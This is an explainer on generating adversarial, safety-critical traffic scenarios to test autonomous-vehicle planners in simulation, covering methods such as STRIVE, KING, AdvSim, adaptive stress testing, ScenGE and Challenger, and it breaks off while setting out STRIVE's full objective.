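# Generating safety-critical driving scenarios to test autonomous vehicles: STRIVE, TrafficGen and CTG

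## What a driving scenario is and why dangerous ones are generated

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or truck that a computer drives without human help, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Developers test these vehicles partly in simulation, where software moves a virtual copy of the vehicle through virtual traffic. Scenario generation creates this traffic. Developers often use it to create dangerous situations. They adjust how the simulated cars around the vehicle move until the driving system makes a mistake, usually a collision, then study the mistake and try to correct it.

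Many recent methods compute these movements with a traffic model, a neural network trained on recordings of real driving. Among these methods, STRIVE (2021) searches for collisions with a particular driving system, TrafficGen (2022) fills a road map with ordinary traffic, and CTG (2022) produces traffic that follows rules the user chooses.

### Why test drives find danger too slowly

*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists three settings for testing: simulation, closed tracks and public roads. Serious accidents are rare, even among human drivers, so finding out whether an autonomous vehicle is safe by counting its accidents on public roads would take a long time.

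In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, calculated how long such a test would have to be. Their benchmark was the death rate on American roads in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose that a vehicle has a probability F of a fatal failure in any given mile. Its probability of driving n miles without one is then (1 − F)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than F needs a clean record so long that a vehicle with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it. Writing C for the confidence required, and solving for n, gives

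n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

With C = 0.95 and F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the test requires about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far, and a single death during that time would lengthen the test.

That is the easiest case, because it assumes the vehicle never fails. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the tester would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate, or 400 years for the same fleet. Showing that the vehicle is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

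The argument is much weaker for lesser accidents. Americans report about 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so driving the same fleet for between one month and three years would be enough to answer the corresponding questions about reported crashes. The argument also depends on fleet size. Google had 55 test vehicles when Kalra and Paddock wrote, whereas *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomous vehicles as already operating on public roads. A fleet of 1,000 cars would cut the 12.5 years to 15 months, but it would still need 40 years to estimate the death rate to within 20%.

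A contributor to a mailing list on system safety, in a message headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that the calculation ignores everything about a car except the miles it has driven without an accident. Nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so in practice test miles add to the confidence a developer already has. This seems right, but it does not make road testing sufficient, and the same writer accepts that strong claims of safety remain hard to prove.

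Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would have to supplement road tests with other methods, such as simulation and scenario testing. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, credit Kalra and Paddock's calculation with prompting the shift, from 2017, to testing vehicles on selected situations instead of accumulated miles. Such selection becomes more necessary as the technology improves, because better driving systems will meet fewer near-collisions and so yield fewer examples to learn from, as Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, which introduced STRIVE. Scenario tests are narrower than road tests, however, because a tester who constructs a hundred dangerous merges learns where the system fails but not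 how often it would fail in a million miles of ordinary driving.

### The parts of a scenario

A scenario is a road map together with the movements of all vehicles on it over several seconds. *TrafficGen* (Feng, Li et al., 2022) represents it as (m, s₁…s_T), where m is the map and each s_t lists the state of every vehicle at time step t.

In one example of a cut-in, a car is travelling in the right-hand lane at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). A slower car in the lane to its left, travelling at 10 metres per second, moves into the right-hand lane and arrives 10 metres ahead of it. The scenario consists of the geometry of the two lanes and a record of each car's position, heading and speed at each time step.

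The car in the right-hand lane is the ego vehicle, meaning the one the system under test drives. Driving systems commonly divide their work among several modules. Song and colleagues describe sensing, which collects data from cameras, radar and other instruments; perception, which identifies objects in the data; planning, which predicts what will happen and chooses a path; and control, which follows that path. Rempe and colleagues use the word planner for everything after perception, and assume that perception is perfect. In the cut-in, the simulator gives the planner the exact position of the other car. This takes less computation than simulating camera images, but it leaves out accidents caused by faulty perception, such as a crash Song and colleagues mention in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a truck against a bright sky.

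The car that cuts in is an adversary if a person or an algorithm chose its movement to make the planner fail. An ordinary driver in a hurry might follow exactly the same path without being an adversary.

### Open loop, closed loop and log replay

Whether the cut-in ends in a crash depends on how the tester runs it. In an open-loop test, the ego vehicle's path is fixed in advance. If the ego vehicle continues at 15 metres per second along that path, the 10-metre gap closes at 5 metres per second and the cars collide after two seconds, regardless of how good the planner is. In a closed-loop test, the planner receives new information throughout the scenario and revises its path in response. A planner that detects the cut-in at once needs to brake at only 1.25 metres per second squared to match the other car's speed before the gap is gone. If it takes half a second to respond, it needs to brake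 at about 1.7 metres per second squared, which is still gentle.

Rempe and colleagues tested both a planner that repeated the recording vehicle's original path and one that replanned five times a second. They found that the repeated path was much easier to cut off, because the reactive planner could often avoid the collision. A crash in an open-loop test is therefore weak evidence against a driving system.

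Closed loop, in this sense, describes only the ego vehicle. The cars around it may still follow a script. The simplest script is log replay, in which the simulator plays back movements from a recording. Every replayed movement really happened, but the replayed cars can't react when the ego vehicle does something the original driver did not. Suppose a van was following close behind in the recording, and the planner brakes for the cut-in earlier than the original driver did. The replayed van keeps to its recorded speed and hits the back of the ego vehicle. A real driver would probably have slowed down, so the crash isn't evidence that the planner drove badly.

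*Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2022), which introduced CTG, makes the same criticism of replayed traffic. Recordings are also full of gaps, because the recording vehicle is moving and other traffic blocks its view. In the Waymo recordings that Feng and colleagues used, only 30% of vehicle trajectories last more than 10 seconds and 12% cover the whole scenario.

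Developers can instead let hand-written formulas drive the other cars, for example one that sets each car's speed from its distance to the car in front. These cars react to the traffic around them, but Rahmani and colleagues observe that such formulas capture traffic in the aggregate and don't reproduce well how much individual drivers vary. Traffic models are meant to learn both reaction and variety from data.

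### From acceleration and steering to a path

A neural network that directly produced positions could make a car slide sideways or turn on the spot. To prevent this, the networks in STRIVE and CTG produce values closer to a driver's pedal and steering inputs. The positions are then calculated with a kinematic model, a set of equations that describe motion without accounting for forces.

CTG uses the unicycle model. It treats the car as a single wheel that rolls in the direction it points. Its two inputs are the acceleration a and the yaw rate ω, which is how fast the heading turns. Given position (x, y), speed v and heading θ, the state after a short time Δt is

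x + v cos θ · Δt,  y + v sin θ · Δt,  v + a · Δt,  θ + ω · Δt

Repeating the step produces a path. The car moves only along its heading, so it cannot slide sideways, but it could spin while standing still because its turning rate ω does not depend on its speed v.

STRIVE uses the kinematic bicycle model, which removes that possibility. The model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, a distance L apart. In its usual form, the heading turns at the rate (v / L) · tan δ, where v is the speed and δ is the angle of the front wheel, so a stationary car cannot turn. In STRIVE, the network supplies the acceleration and the change in yaw rate instead of a steering angle. For the car that cuts in at 10 metres per second, with axles 2.7 metres apart, a steering angle of 3 degrees turns the heading by about 11 degrees in a second. If the driver holds that heading for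 a little under a second and then steers back for another second, the car crosses a lane 3.5 metres wide in just under three seconds.

When Zhong and colleagues removed the unicycle model from CTG, in a test where vehicles had to obey a speed limit, the share of simulated vehicles that collided or left the road rose from about 16% to about 61%. But a kinematic model like this one guarantees only the geometry of the movement. It doesn't model tyres, so a path can require more grip than the road offers unless the developer adds limits. It also allows a vehicle to turn smoothly into oncoming traffic.

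### Two collections of recorded driving

The three methods learned from two public datasets. One of them, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), contains 1,000 clips of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, about 5.5 hours in all. Annotators marked every object twice a second, and an average frame contains 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians. The team selected the clips by hand for dense traffic, unusual manoeuvres and potentially dangerous situations such as jaywalking, so they are not a random sample.

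The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is far larger. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues describe more than 100,000 segments from six American cities, each 20 seconds long and sampled at 10 Hz, for a total of 574 hours. They found the segments by searching a much bigger archive for interactions between road users, with queries such as whether one vehicle changed lanes at a given time, so cut-ins are easy to find. Feng and colleagues report that TrafficGen had about 70,000 scenarios available, probably because Waymo sets aside 70% of the data for training.

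Neither nuScenes nor the Waymo data is likely to contain more than a handful of crashes, and Rempe and colleagues state that nuScenes contains none. Its 5.5 hours of driving cover about 55 miles at 16 km/h, the average speed of the drives from which Caesar and colleagues chose their clips. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the expected number of crashes for the recording car is roughly 0.0001. For the Waymo data, it is about 0.03, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour. Counting the surrounding cars as well would raise both numbers, but hardly enough to train or test a driving system. Researchers who want a large set of collisions therefore have to generate them, using traffic models trained almost entirely on drivers who did not crash.

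### What the three methods take in and produce

Of the three methods, only STRIVE is adversarial by design. Zhong and colleagues, who developed CTG, treat generating dangerous scenarios as one instance of controllable simulation, and they mention a cut-in as an example of what a tester might request. Their own experiments used non-adversarial rules, such as keeping to a speed limit or stopping at a stop sign, and later work adapted CTG to generate adversarial scenarios. TrafficGen includes no definition of failure.

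| Method | Input | Output | Purpose | Adversarial by design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | A planner, a road map and a recorded scene | An 8-second scenario in which the planner collides, with an escape path for the ego vehicle if the search finds one | To find and correct failures of that planner | Yes |
| TrafficGen | A road map and, optionally, some existing traffic | New vehicles on the map, with long trajectories | To supply varied, ordinary traffic for testing and training | No |
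| CTG | A road map, the recent movements of the vehicles and a rule from the user | Trajectories that look like real driving and tend to obey the rule | To give the user control over realistic traffic | No |

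## Choosing what counts as a failure and how to search for it

A tester who wants a particular planner to fail can treat the task as an optimisation problem. Let τ₀ be the path of the ego vehicle and τ₁ … τ_N the trajectories of the other vehicles. An adversarial loss L gives each scenario a number, which falls as the scenario comes closer to the failure the tester wants. The problem is to

minimise L(τ₀, τ₁, …, τ_N), where τ₀ = π(τ₁, …, τ_N)

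π is the planner, which turns the movements of the other vehicles into a path for the ego vehicle. Whenever the tester changes the adversary's movements, the planner may produce a different path, and often the tester can only find that path by running the planner. Each run is a query, and queries account for much of the computation in a search.

The tester has to decide what L measures, which trajectories may change and how to search for its minimum. Researchers tried most of the basic search methods between 2018 and 2022. The methods from 2025 and 2026 combine them with generative models.

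### Which failure to look for

Most methods look for collisions, which a simulator can detect by checking whether the rectangles representing two cars overlap. This check alone is a poor loss because it gives the same result whether the cars miss each other by one metre or a hundred, and a search needs a quantity that shows whether it is getting closer to a collision.

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) combines several such quantities in its loss. The terms measure how far the planned path departs from the path a human driver took in the same scene, as well as collisions, lane violations, hard acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. *AdvSim* maximises the sum of these terms, which is equivalent to minimising its negative.

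They also tested the terms separately on a driving system called P3. In the original scenes, P3's plans led to a collision within five seconds in 8.5% of cases. Searching with the collision term alone raised this to 30.6%, and adding the human-driving term raised it to 32.0%. The terms for comfort and traffic rules, used alone, produced collisions in only 9.0% of cases, although they made P3 swerve harder. A tester therefore can't conclude much about collisions from a search for harsh driving. Minimising the closest distance between the two cars, a natural way to look for near misses, produced collisions in only 13.5% of cases, possibly because cars in neighbouring lanes often pass close to each other without danger.

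A loss that rewards only collisions also favours scenarios in which the planner cannot avoid one, and these are the least useful tests. In the cut-in described earlier, gentle braking is enough because the adversary arrives 10 metres ahead. If the search reduces the gap to 2 metres, the planner needs to brake at 6.25 metres per second squared, which is an emergency stop. At 1 metre it needs 12.5, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. Wang and colleagues guard against this by rejecting any adversary path that would hit the ego vehicle on its originally recorded path, so at least one safe path remains.

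### Which vehicles may change

AdvSim picks the adversary in advance with a simple rule, such as taking the closest vehicle that could reach the ego vehicle. This keeps the search small, but it can overlook a more dangerous vehicle further away. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) instead selects the attacker during the search. All the adversaries may move, but the loss counts only the one with the smallest average distance to the ego vehicle.

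Adding adversaries doesn't reliably produce more collisions. P3 collided in 32.0% of scenarios when AdvSim could change one vehicle's trajectory, 33.5% with two vehicles and 26.9% with five. KING's success rate fell from 86% with one adversary to 79% with four. Each extra vehicle can leave the road or hit another adversary, and both methods exclude such scenarios as implausible.

Having several adversaries also makes a crash harder to explain. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, May 2026) addresses this by giving the vehicles fixed roles. A language model chooses the type of collision, such as a rear-end or crossing conflict, and names one primary adversary. Up to two supporting vehicles may block the ego vehicle's escape but may not touch it, so any collision can be attributed to the primary adversary. In the easy case, where the ego vehicle repeated its recorded path, the method caused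 collisions in 92.6% of scenes. Against three controllers that could react, using the outcome of each failed attack to choose new trajectories raised the success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points.

### Black-box search: AdvSim

A black-box search uses only the driving system's outputs. AdvSim starts from a recorded scene and chooses the adversary's acceleration and change of curvature at each time step, within set limits. A bicycle model turns these values into a path. The method then runs the driving system on the altered scene, computes the loss and uses it to choose the next candidate.

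Wang and colleagues tested systems that take their input from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, so AdvSim also has to alter the sensor data. It deletes the laser points from the adversary's old position, fills the hole with simulated background and adds simulated points at the new position. It also removes the points that the adversary would now hide. This lets AdvSim find perception failures. In one scenario it moved a bus, and the ego vehicle hit a pedestrian crossing nearby.

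Bayesian optimisation performed best of the five search algorithms compared. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses that model to choose the next candidate. It used 75 queries per scenario and produced collisions in 28.5% of cases. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines its best candidates, used 1,600 queries and reached 23.3%.

AdvSim raised the average collision rate across four driving systems from about 14% to about 33%. The starting rate is high for scenes that human drivers had driven through. Wang and colleagues had selected scenes with close interactions. They also ran the test in open loop, with each system producing a single five-second plan from one second of data, so some of these collisions would probably not happen in closed loop.

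Testers can't save many queries by reusing scenarios found for one system to test another. In the scenarios that AdvSim found for a system called NMP, NMP collided in 42.2% of cases, but another system, P3, collided in only 14.0%. In those found for a simple imitation-learning system, P3 collided in 6.8% of cases, less often than in the unaltered scenes.

### Gradients through the vehicle model: KING

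A gradient shows, without guesswork, which way to change each input to reduce the loss. But many simulators and driving systems don't supply gradients, so KING uses only the part of the gradient that is easy to compute.

Suppose the adversary's control input at some moment is a, its state is s_adv and the ego vehicle's state is s_ego. The effect of a on the loss is

dL/da = (∂L/∂s_adv)(ds_adv/da) + (∂L/∂s_ego)(ds_ego/da)

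The first term describes what happens if the adversary moves and the ego vehicle stays on its current path. Computing it requires only the bicycle model, which is differentiable. The second term describes how the ego vehicle's reaction changes the outcome, and computing it requires gradients through the planner and whatever produces the planner's input. KING drops the second term. It reruns the planner in closed loop after each adjustment, so the ego vehicle still reacts, but the search does not account for that reaction when choosing each adjustment.

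KING's loss adds two penalties to the distance term, one for adversaries that come too close to each other and one for adversaries that approach the edge of the road. Hanselmann and colleagues tested it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on 80 routes with one, two or four adversaries. Each scenario lasted 20 seconds. The planner was a neural network trained to imitate an expert driver, and it received the true positions of all vehicles.

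Within 180 seconds of computation per route on one graphics processor, KING found a collision in 82.5% of cases. The best black-box method, an evolutionary algorithm, reached 68.3%, and random search reached 66.7%. KING took about as long as the evolutionary algorithm to solve the first half of the scenarios, so its advantage was in the harder ones. Bayesian optimisation, which had done best in AdvSim, did slightly worse than random search, probably because it works best with few variables and KING searches over 160 for each adversary.

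Computing the full gradient gave a worse result, 75.8%, because each step took longer and fewer fit into the budget. Hanselmann and colleagues expect the dropped term to matter more as planners become harder to attack, so this may change. Their expectation makes sense because the shortcut assumes that the ego vehicle won't swerve. STRIVE also follows gradients, but it searches the inputs of a traffic model and uses a learned stand-in for the planner.

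### Reinforcement learning: adaptive stress testing

AdvSim and KING look for any collision that satisfies their constraints, while adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely one. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. The program controls the surroundings of the system under test. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied the method to an aircraft collision avoidance system to find the most likely ways for two aircraft to come dangerously close.

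*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. At each time step, the program sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the error in the car's sensors. It receives a penalty of log(1 + M), where M measures how far these choices are from normal behaviour relative to the usual variation. A collision ends the run with no further penalty, but a run that ends without a collision receives a penalty of at least 10,000 points. The program therefore learns to cause a collision with as little unusual behaviour as possible.

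"Normal" behaviour here means whatever behaviour the tester assumed. Koren and colleagues modelled a pedestrian who holds a steady course on average, and they acknowledge that real behaviour depends on more than that. The method also finds a likely failure without estimating its probability, so testers use other techniques for that, such as importance sampling.

The car in this test followed a simple formula that ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. In one of three scenarios, the search exposed this flaw when a pedestrian walked almost straight across and the car reacted too late. In the other two, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues judged the pedestrian at fault. They suggested counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but this requires a formal definition of blame. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with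 Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, observed that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and the same kinds of failure repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and found a larger and more varied set of failures.

The reinforcement learning search needs between 800,000 and 1 million simulator steps per scenario. Koren and colleagues report that this is less than 1% of the steps required by tree search, an older method that explores branching sequences of actions, but their figures support this in only two of the three scenarios. They also multiplied the length of an average tree search by 100 to allow for the repeated runs needed for a reliable result. A single tree search took about 18,500 steps in the easiest scenario, far fewer than reinforcement learning, and about 16 million in the hardest. However, reinforcement learning found collisions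 that were more probable than those found by tree search in all three scenarios.

This version of reinforcement learning reads the simulator's internal state, which tree search doesn't need, and has to start again for every new starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) revised the method to address both problems.

### A language model that proposes the threat: ScenGE

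All these searches start with traffic already on the map and change how it moves, so they can't make a pedestrian step out from behind a parked truck if the scene contains no pedestrian. Song and colleagues distinguish search-based generation from knowledge-based generation, in which experts work out what might go wrong. ScenGE, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) present in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, uses a large language model in place of the experts and then applies a search.

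The user describes a harmless scene in a sentence. The language model draws on a small library of traffic regulations, driving-test questions and common types of crash to propose one adversary, with its type, position and behaviour. ScenGE turns the proposal into a program that runs in CARLA. It then adds ten background vehicles, selects the four whose movements are most relevant to the ego vehicle and the adversary, and adjusts their trajectories by gradient steps. These steps move the four vehicles closer to the ego vehicle and into its line of sight to the adversary, while another term keeps their motion smooth.

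This optimisation runs offline on recorded trajectories and does not query the planner. Liu and colleagues report that it takes 0.024 GPU hours per scenario, or about a minute and a half, compared with 0.06 for AdvSim. In the final test, the background vehicles follow their new paths as scripted, and only the ego vehicle reacts.

ScenGE caused collisions in 82.0% of runs, averaged over three driving agents trained with reinforcement learning. The next best method, ChatScene, which also uses a language model, reached 75.1%, and AdvSim reached 41.7%. The advertised improvement of 31.96% is the difference in percentage points from the average of five earlier methods, and the gain over the best of them is about 7 points. ScenGE had a much smaller effect on LMDrive, a driving system built on a large language model. LMDrive's driving score fell from 87.7 in harmless scenes to 83.7 with the adversary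 alone and 80.4 with the background vehicles as well, but repeated runs varied by about as much as the second drop.

How the methods rank also depends on which failure is counted. Of the six methods, ScenGE's scenarios produced the most collisions but the least driving off the road and the fewest missed stop signs. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the scenarios expose deeper faults than rule-breaking. A simpler explanation is that the ego vehicles crashed early. They completed only 47% of their routes on average, which left less road on which to break a rule.

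Liu and colleagues also recreated two scenarios with a real autonomous vehicle on a closed road, running each 15 times. In 11 runs of the first, the vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian who emerged from hiding. In 9 runs of the second, it failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn. This suggests that the threats also exist outside the simulator. Liu and colleagues don't identify the vehicle, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to others.

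### Comparing the cost and the access required

The table counts planner decisions, meaning each time the driving system produces a plan or a control command during the search. The KING figure is for a search that uses its full budget, which allows about 95 simulated runs of 80 decisions each.

| Search | Planner decisions per scenario | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| AdvSim, with Bayesian optimisation | 75 | The system's output |
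| KING | Up to about 7,600 | The system's output, and a differentiable model of the vehicles |
| Adaptive stress testing, with reinforcement learning | 800,000 to 1 million | The simulator's internal state, in the 2019 version |
| ScenGE | None during optimisation | A recorded ego path |

Query counts don't translate directly into time, because the formula in the pedestrian test needs far less computation per decision than a neural network that processes LiDAR data. AdvSim's count is also low because its test is open-loop, so each query produces a single plan. AdvSim is still the obvious method to try first for a slow planner whose internals the tester can't access. ScenGE needs no queries, but it can't adapt the background traffic to how a particular planner responds.

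### Rendering the attack for systems that use cameras: Challenger

Many recent driving systems are end-to-end, meaning that one trained system turns sensor data into a driving plan. If the sensors are cameras, the system needs images as input and cannot use a list of vehicle positions. Changing the positions in a recorded scene does not help either, because the recorded images still show the adversary where it originally was.

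A simulator with a graphics engine, such as CARLA, can render new images. Hanselmann and colleagues used CARLA to attack TransFuser, a driving system that uses a camera and LiDAR, and caused collisions in at least 80% of scenarios. But CARLA's images are visibly artificial, so a system trained on real footage may fail on them for that reason alone.

*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates realistic video instead. Rendering every candidate would take far too long, so Challenger searches over trajectories and renders only the result. It starts with a recorded nuScenes scene and picks a vehicle that comes near the ego vehicle. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a sample in many small denoising steps, proposes a batch of trajectories for that vehicle. Challenger simulates each one with a bicycle model and scores it. Trajectories score higher for coming close to the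 ego vehicle and lower for leaving the road or hitting anything. Challenger then resamples the batch in favour of the better trajectories, adds some noise, denoises them and scores them again, for five rounds in all.

Challenger avoids collisions at this stage partly because its video model wasn't trained on crashes and can't render one convincingly. It also discards any scene in which the original driver's path would no longer be safe. A second diffusion model then renders the scene as seen by six cameras. A typical scene takes 819 seconds, nearly half of it for rendering. The search never queries the driving system, so the same videos can be used to test several systems.

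Xu and colleagues tested four end-to-end systems on 156 adversarial scenes. They also rendered the original, harmless scenes with the same video model to check whether artificial images alone caused failures. The table gives the share of plans that led to a collision, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds.

| System | Original video | Original scenes, re-rendered | Adversarial scenes |
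|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

Re-rendering accounts for only a small part of the increase in collision rate. The rate was 6 to 19 times as high in the adversarial scenes as in the re-rendered ones. This comparison is imperfect because the video model draws aggressive manoeuvres slightly less consistently than ordinary driving.

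The failures look plausible. In one scene, a car to the right of the ego vehicle tried to overtake. UniAD predicted that the car would turn right and did not yield, probably because cars in the right-hand lane usually turned right in its training data.

These tests are open loop, like AdvSim's. The cameras follow the original driver's path regardless of what the system plans, so if the system began to brake, the camera images would not show the gap to the other car widening. The collision rates therefore measure only how often a system produces a dangerous three-second plan.

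## Searching a learned traffic model for collisions: STRIVE

AdvSim and KING adjust an adversary's controls directly, but a driver would take few of the smooth paths this can produce. STRIVE instead adjusts the inputs to a traffic model. The model decodes these inputs into a trajectory for every vehicle in the scene and assigns the inputs a probability. STRIVE can therefore measure how unusual the traffic has become at each step of its search for a collision.

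A developer trains the traffic model once. For each recorded scene, STRIVE fits the model to the recording, searches for a collision with the planner, and then searches for an ego path that avoids the collision.

### One latent vector for each vehicle

The traffic model is a conditional variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses its input into a short list of numbers called a latent vector, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from that vector. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a probability distribution over latent vectors, so a user can generate new examples by drawing a vector at random and decoding it. "Conditional" means that the networks also receive information about the situation, which in STRIVE is a map and two seconds of past movement. The model then generates the next six seconds of movement in twelve half-second steps.

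Each vehicle i has its own latent vector zⁱ of 32 numbers. It covers what the past leaves open, such as whether a car approaching a junction will turn or go straight on. The model has three main parts:

- The posterior network is the encoder. It receives the past and the recorded future, and produces a distribution over latent vectors that reproduce that future.
- The prior network receives only the past and the map. For each vehicle, it produces a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 32 numbers, which together describe the futures that are plausible at that moment.
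- The decoder turns the latent vectors and the past into trajectories.

All three are graph neural networks in which each vehicle is a node connected to every other vehicle. A small network computes a message for each pair of vehicles from their features and their relative position and heading. For each vehicle, the graph network takes the maximum of each component across the incoming messages, and another small network combines the result with the vehicle's own features.

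At every half-second step, the decoder repeats this exchange and then outputs two controls for each vehicle, which the bicycle model converts into the vehicle's next position. Because the vehicles exchange messages throughout, changing one latent vector can change several trajectories. In the cut-in described earlier, if the search alters the vector of the car that changes lanes, a car behind it may brake.

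The advantage of searching the latent space must come mainly from the decoder's training, because nearby latent vectors decode to driving that resembles the recordings, whereas most combinations of accelerations do not. Rempe and colleagues describe the latent space as low-dimensional, which usually makes a search easier, but each vehicle's latent vector has 32 numbers, more than the 24 needed to set two controls at each of twelve steps.

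### Training on ordinary traffic

The model trains on the cars and trucks in nuScenes by minimising

L = L_recon + 0.004 · L_KL + 0.05 · L_agent + 0.1 · L_env

L_recon is the squared difference between the recorded future and the one the decoder reconstructs from the posterior's latent vector. L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior distribution is from the prior. Reducing it brings the two closer, so that vectors drawn from the prior, which does not use the future, also decode to realistic driving. L_agent penalises overlap between vehicles, and L_env penalises driving off the road.

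To test the model as a predictor, Rempe and colleagues drew ten futures for each vehicle in held-out scenes. The closest of the ten was on average 1.75 metres from the vehicle's true position over the six seconds and 3.57 metres from it at the end. AgentFormer, the best of the other models they compared, had errors of 1.45 and 2.86 metres. Removing the bicycle model reduced STRIVE's errors to 1.60 and 3.17 metres. They kept the bicycle model because the search can push latent vectors outside the range covered in the decoder's training, where only the bicycle model guarantees realistic vehicle motion.

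The traffic model makes mistakes even without the search for collisions. In a test on cars and trucks, 10.6% of its sampled trajectories strayed off the drivable area, and 5.6% of the vehicles overlapped another vehicle. Some of the odd driving in STRIVE's scenarios may therefore come from the model rather than the search.

### Selecting scenes where a crash is possible

Rempe and colleagues began with 1,200 eight-second sequences from nuScenes, some of which overlap because they come from the same 20-second clips. In many of them nothing is close enough to hit the ego vehicle, and a search would waste several minutes finding that out. STRIVE therefore samples 20 futures for each sequence from the traffic model and keeps the sequence only if at least one future meets all of these conditions:

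- another vehicle comes within 10 metres of the ego vehicle;
- that vehicle is not behind the ego vehicle at that moment;
- no non-drivable ground separates the two;
- the ego vehicle moves faster than 1 metre per second at some point, since a stationary car has no chance to avoid anything.

For the rule-based planner described below, 496 sequences passed the filter. The filter identifies one vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash, but STRIVE does not use this, and its search often selects a different vehicle.

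Next, STRIVE expresses the recorded scene as latent vectors. The posterior network supplies a first estimate, and 175 gradient steps refine it until the decoded trajectories match the recording, except the ego vehicle's, which has to match the path that the planner under test takes in the unmodified scene. The attack starts from the resulting vectors, z_init.

### A differentiable stand-in for the planner

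STRIVE treats the planner as a black box that returns a path but no gradients. To obtain gradients, it gives the ego vehicle a latent vector as well, z_plan, and adjusts this vector so that the decoded ego path imitates the planner's real one. Each of the 200 iterations of the search has four steps:

1. The decoder turns all the latent vectors into trajectories, including a predicted path for the ego vehicle.
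2. The planner drives through the scene with the other vehicles on their decoded trajectories, which yields its actual path.
3. STRIVE adjusts z_plan to bring the predicted path closer to the actual one.
4. STRIVE computes the collision loss with the predicted path and follows its gradient back through the decoder to adjust the other vehicles' latent vectors.

The adjustment in step 3 minimises

‖predicted path − actual path‖² − α · log p(z_plan)

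where p is the probability under the prior network. With α at only 0.00001, the match matters far more than whether the planner drives like the people in the recordings.

Unlike KING's gradient, STRIVE's can account for how the ego vehicle reacts to the adversary, because the ego vehicle is part of the graph and its predicted path changes when another vehicle moves. However, the traffic model learned this reaction from human drivers, so the prediction may differ from the real planner's response until the next iteration corrects it.

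At the end of the search, the predicted path differed from the actual one by an average of 0.28 metres for a planner that replays a recorded path and 1.23 metres for the rule-based planner. Rempe and colleagues consider 1.23 metres reasonable for a car 4.08 metres long. It is less reassuring relative to a car's width, because a sideways error of that size can turn a hit into a miss. They measured the error only in scenarios where the attack succeeded and the collision was avoidable. Errors in the failed attacks may be larger, and inaccurate predictions could be one reason those attacks failed.

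The planner has to run once per iteration, making five decisions a second for six seconds, so 200 iterations require about 6,000 decisions per scenario. That is somewhat fewer than KING's maximum but far more than AdvSim needs.

### How the collision loss selects an adversary

AdvSim chooses its adversary in advance. STRIVE lets every vehicle move and uses a softmin, a smooth version of taking the minimum, to concentrate on the one closest to a collision. Let d(i, t) be the distance between vehicle i and the predicted ego position at time t. The weight of that vehicle at that time is

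δ(i, t) = exp(−d(i, t)) / Σ exp(−d(j, s))

where the sum runs over all vehicles j and all time steps s. The adversarial loss is the weighted sum of squared distances:

L_adv = Σ δ(i, t) · d(i, t)²

Suppose a scene has a single time step and three vehicles, 2, 5 and 10 metres from the ego vehicle. The exponentials of their negative distances are 0.1353, 0.0067 and 0.00005, which add up to 0.1421. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.952, 0.047 and 0.0003. If the weights stay fixed during a gradient step, the loss pulls the nearest vehicle towards the ego vehicle about eight times as hard as the second and about 600 times as hard as the third. Without such weights, every vehicle in the scene would converge on the ego vehicle at once.

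Only differences in distance affect the weights. Vehicles at 20, 23 and 28 metres receive the same weights as those at 2, 5 and 10, so one vehicle can receive most of the weight while it is still far away. If two vehicles are at almost the same distance, they share the weight, and the search can still switch from one to the other.

STRIVE also sets the weight to zero for any vehicle behind the ego vehicle (outside the 180-degree field in front of it). Otherwise the search would produce many rear-end collisions caused by a negligent following driver.

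### Keeping the rest of the traffic plausible

The full objective for the other vehicles is

2 · L_adv + L_prior + L_init + 20 · (L_agent + L_env + L_plan)

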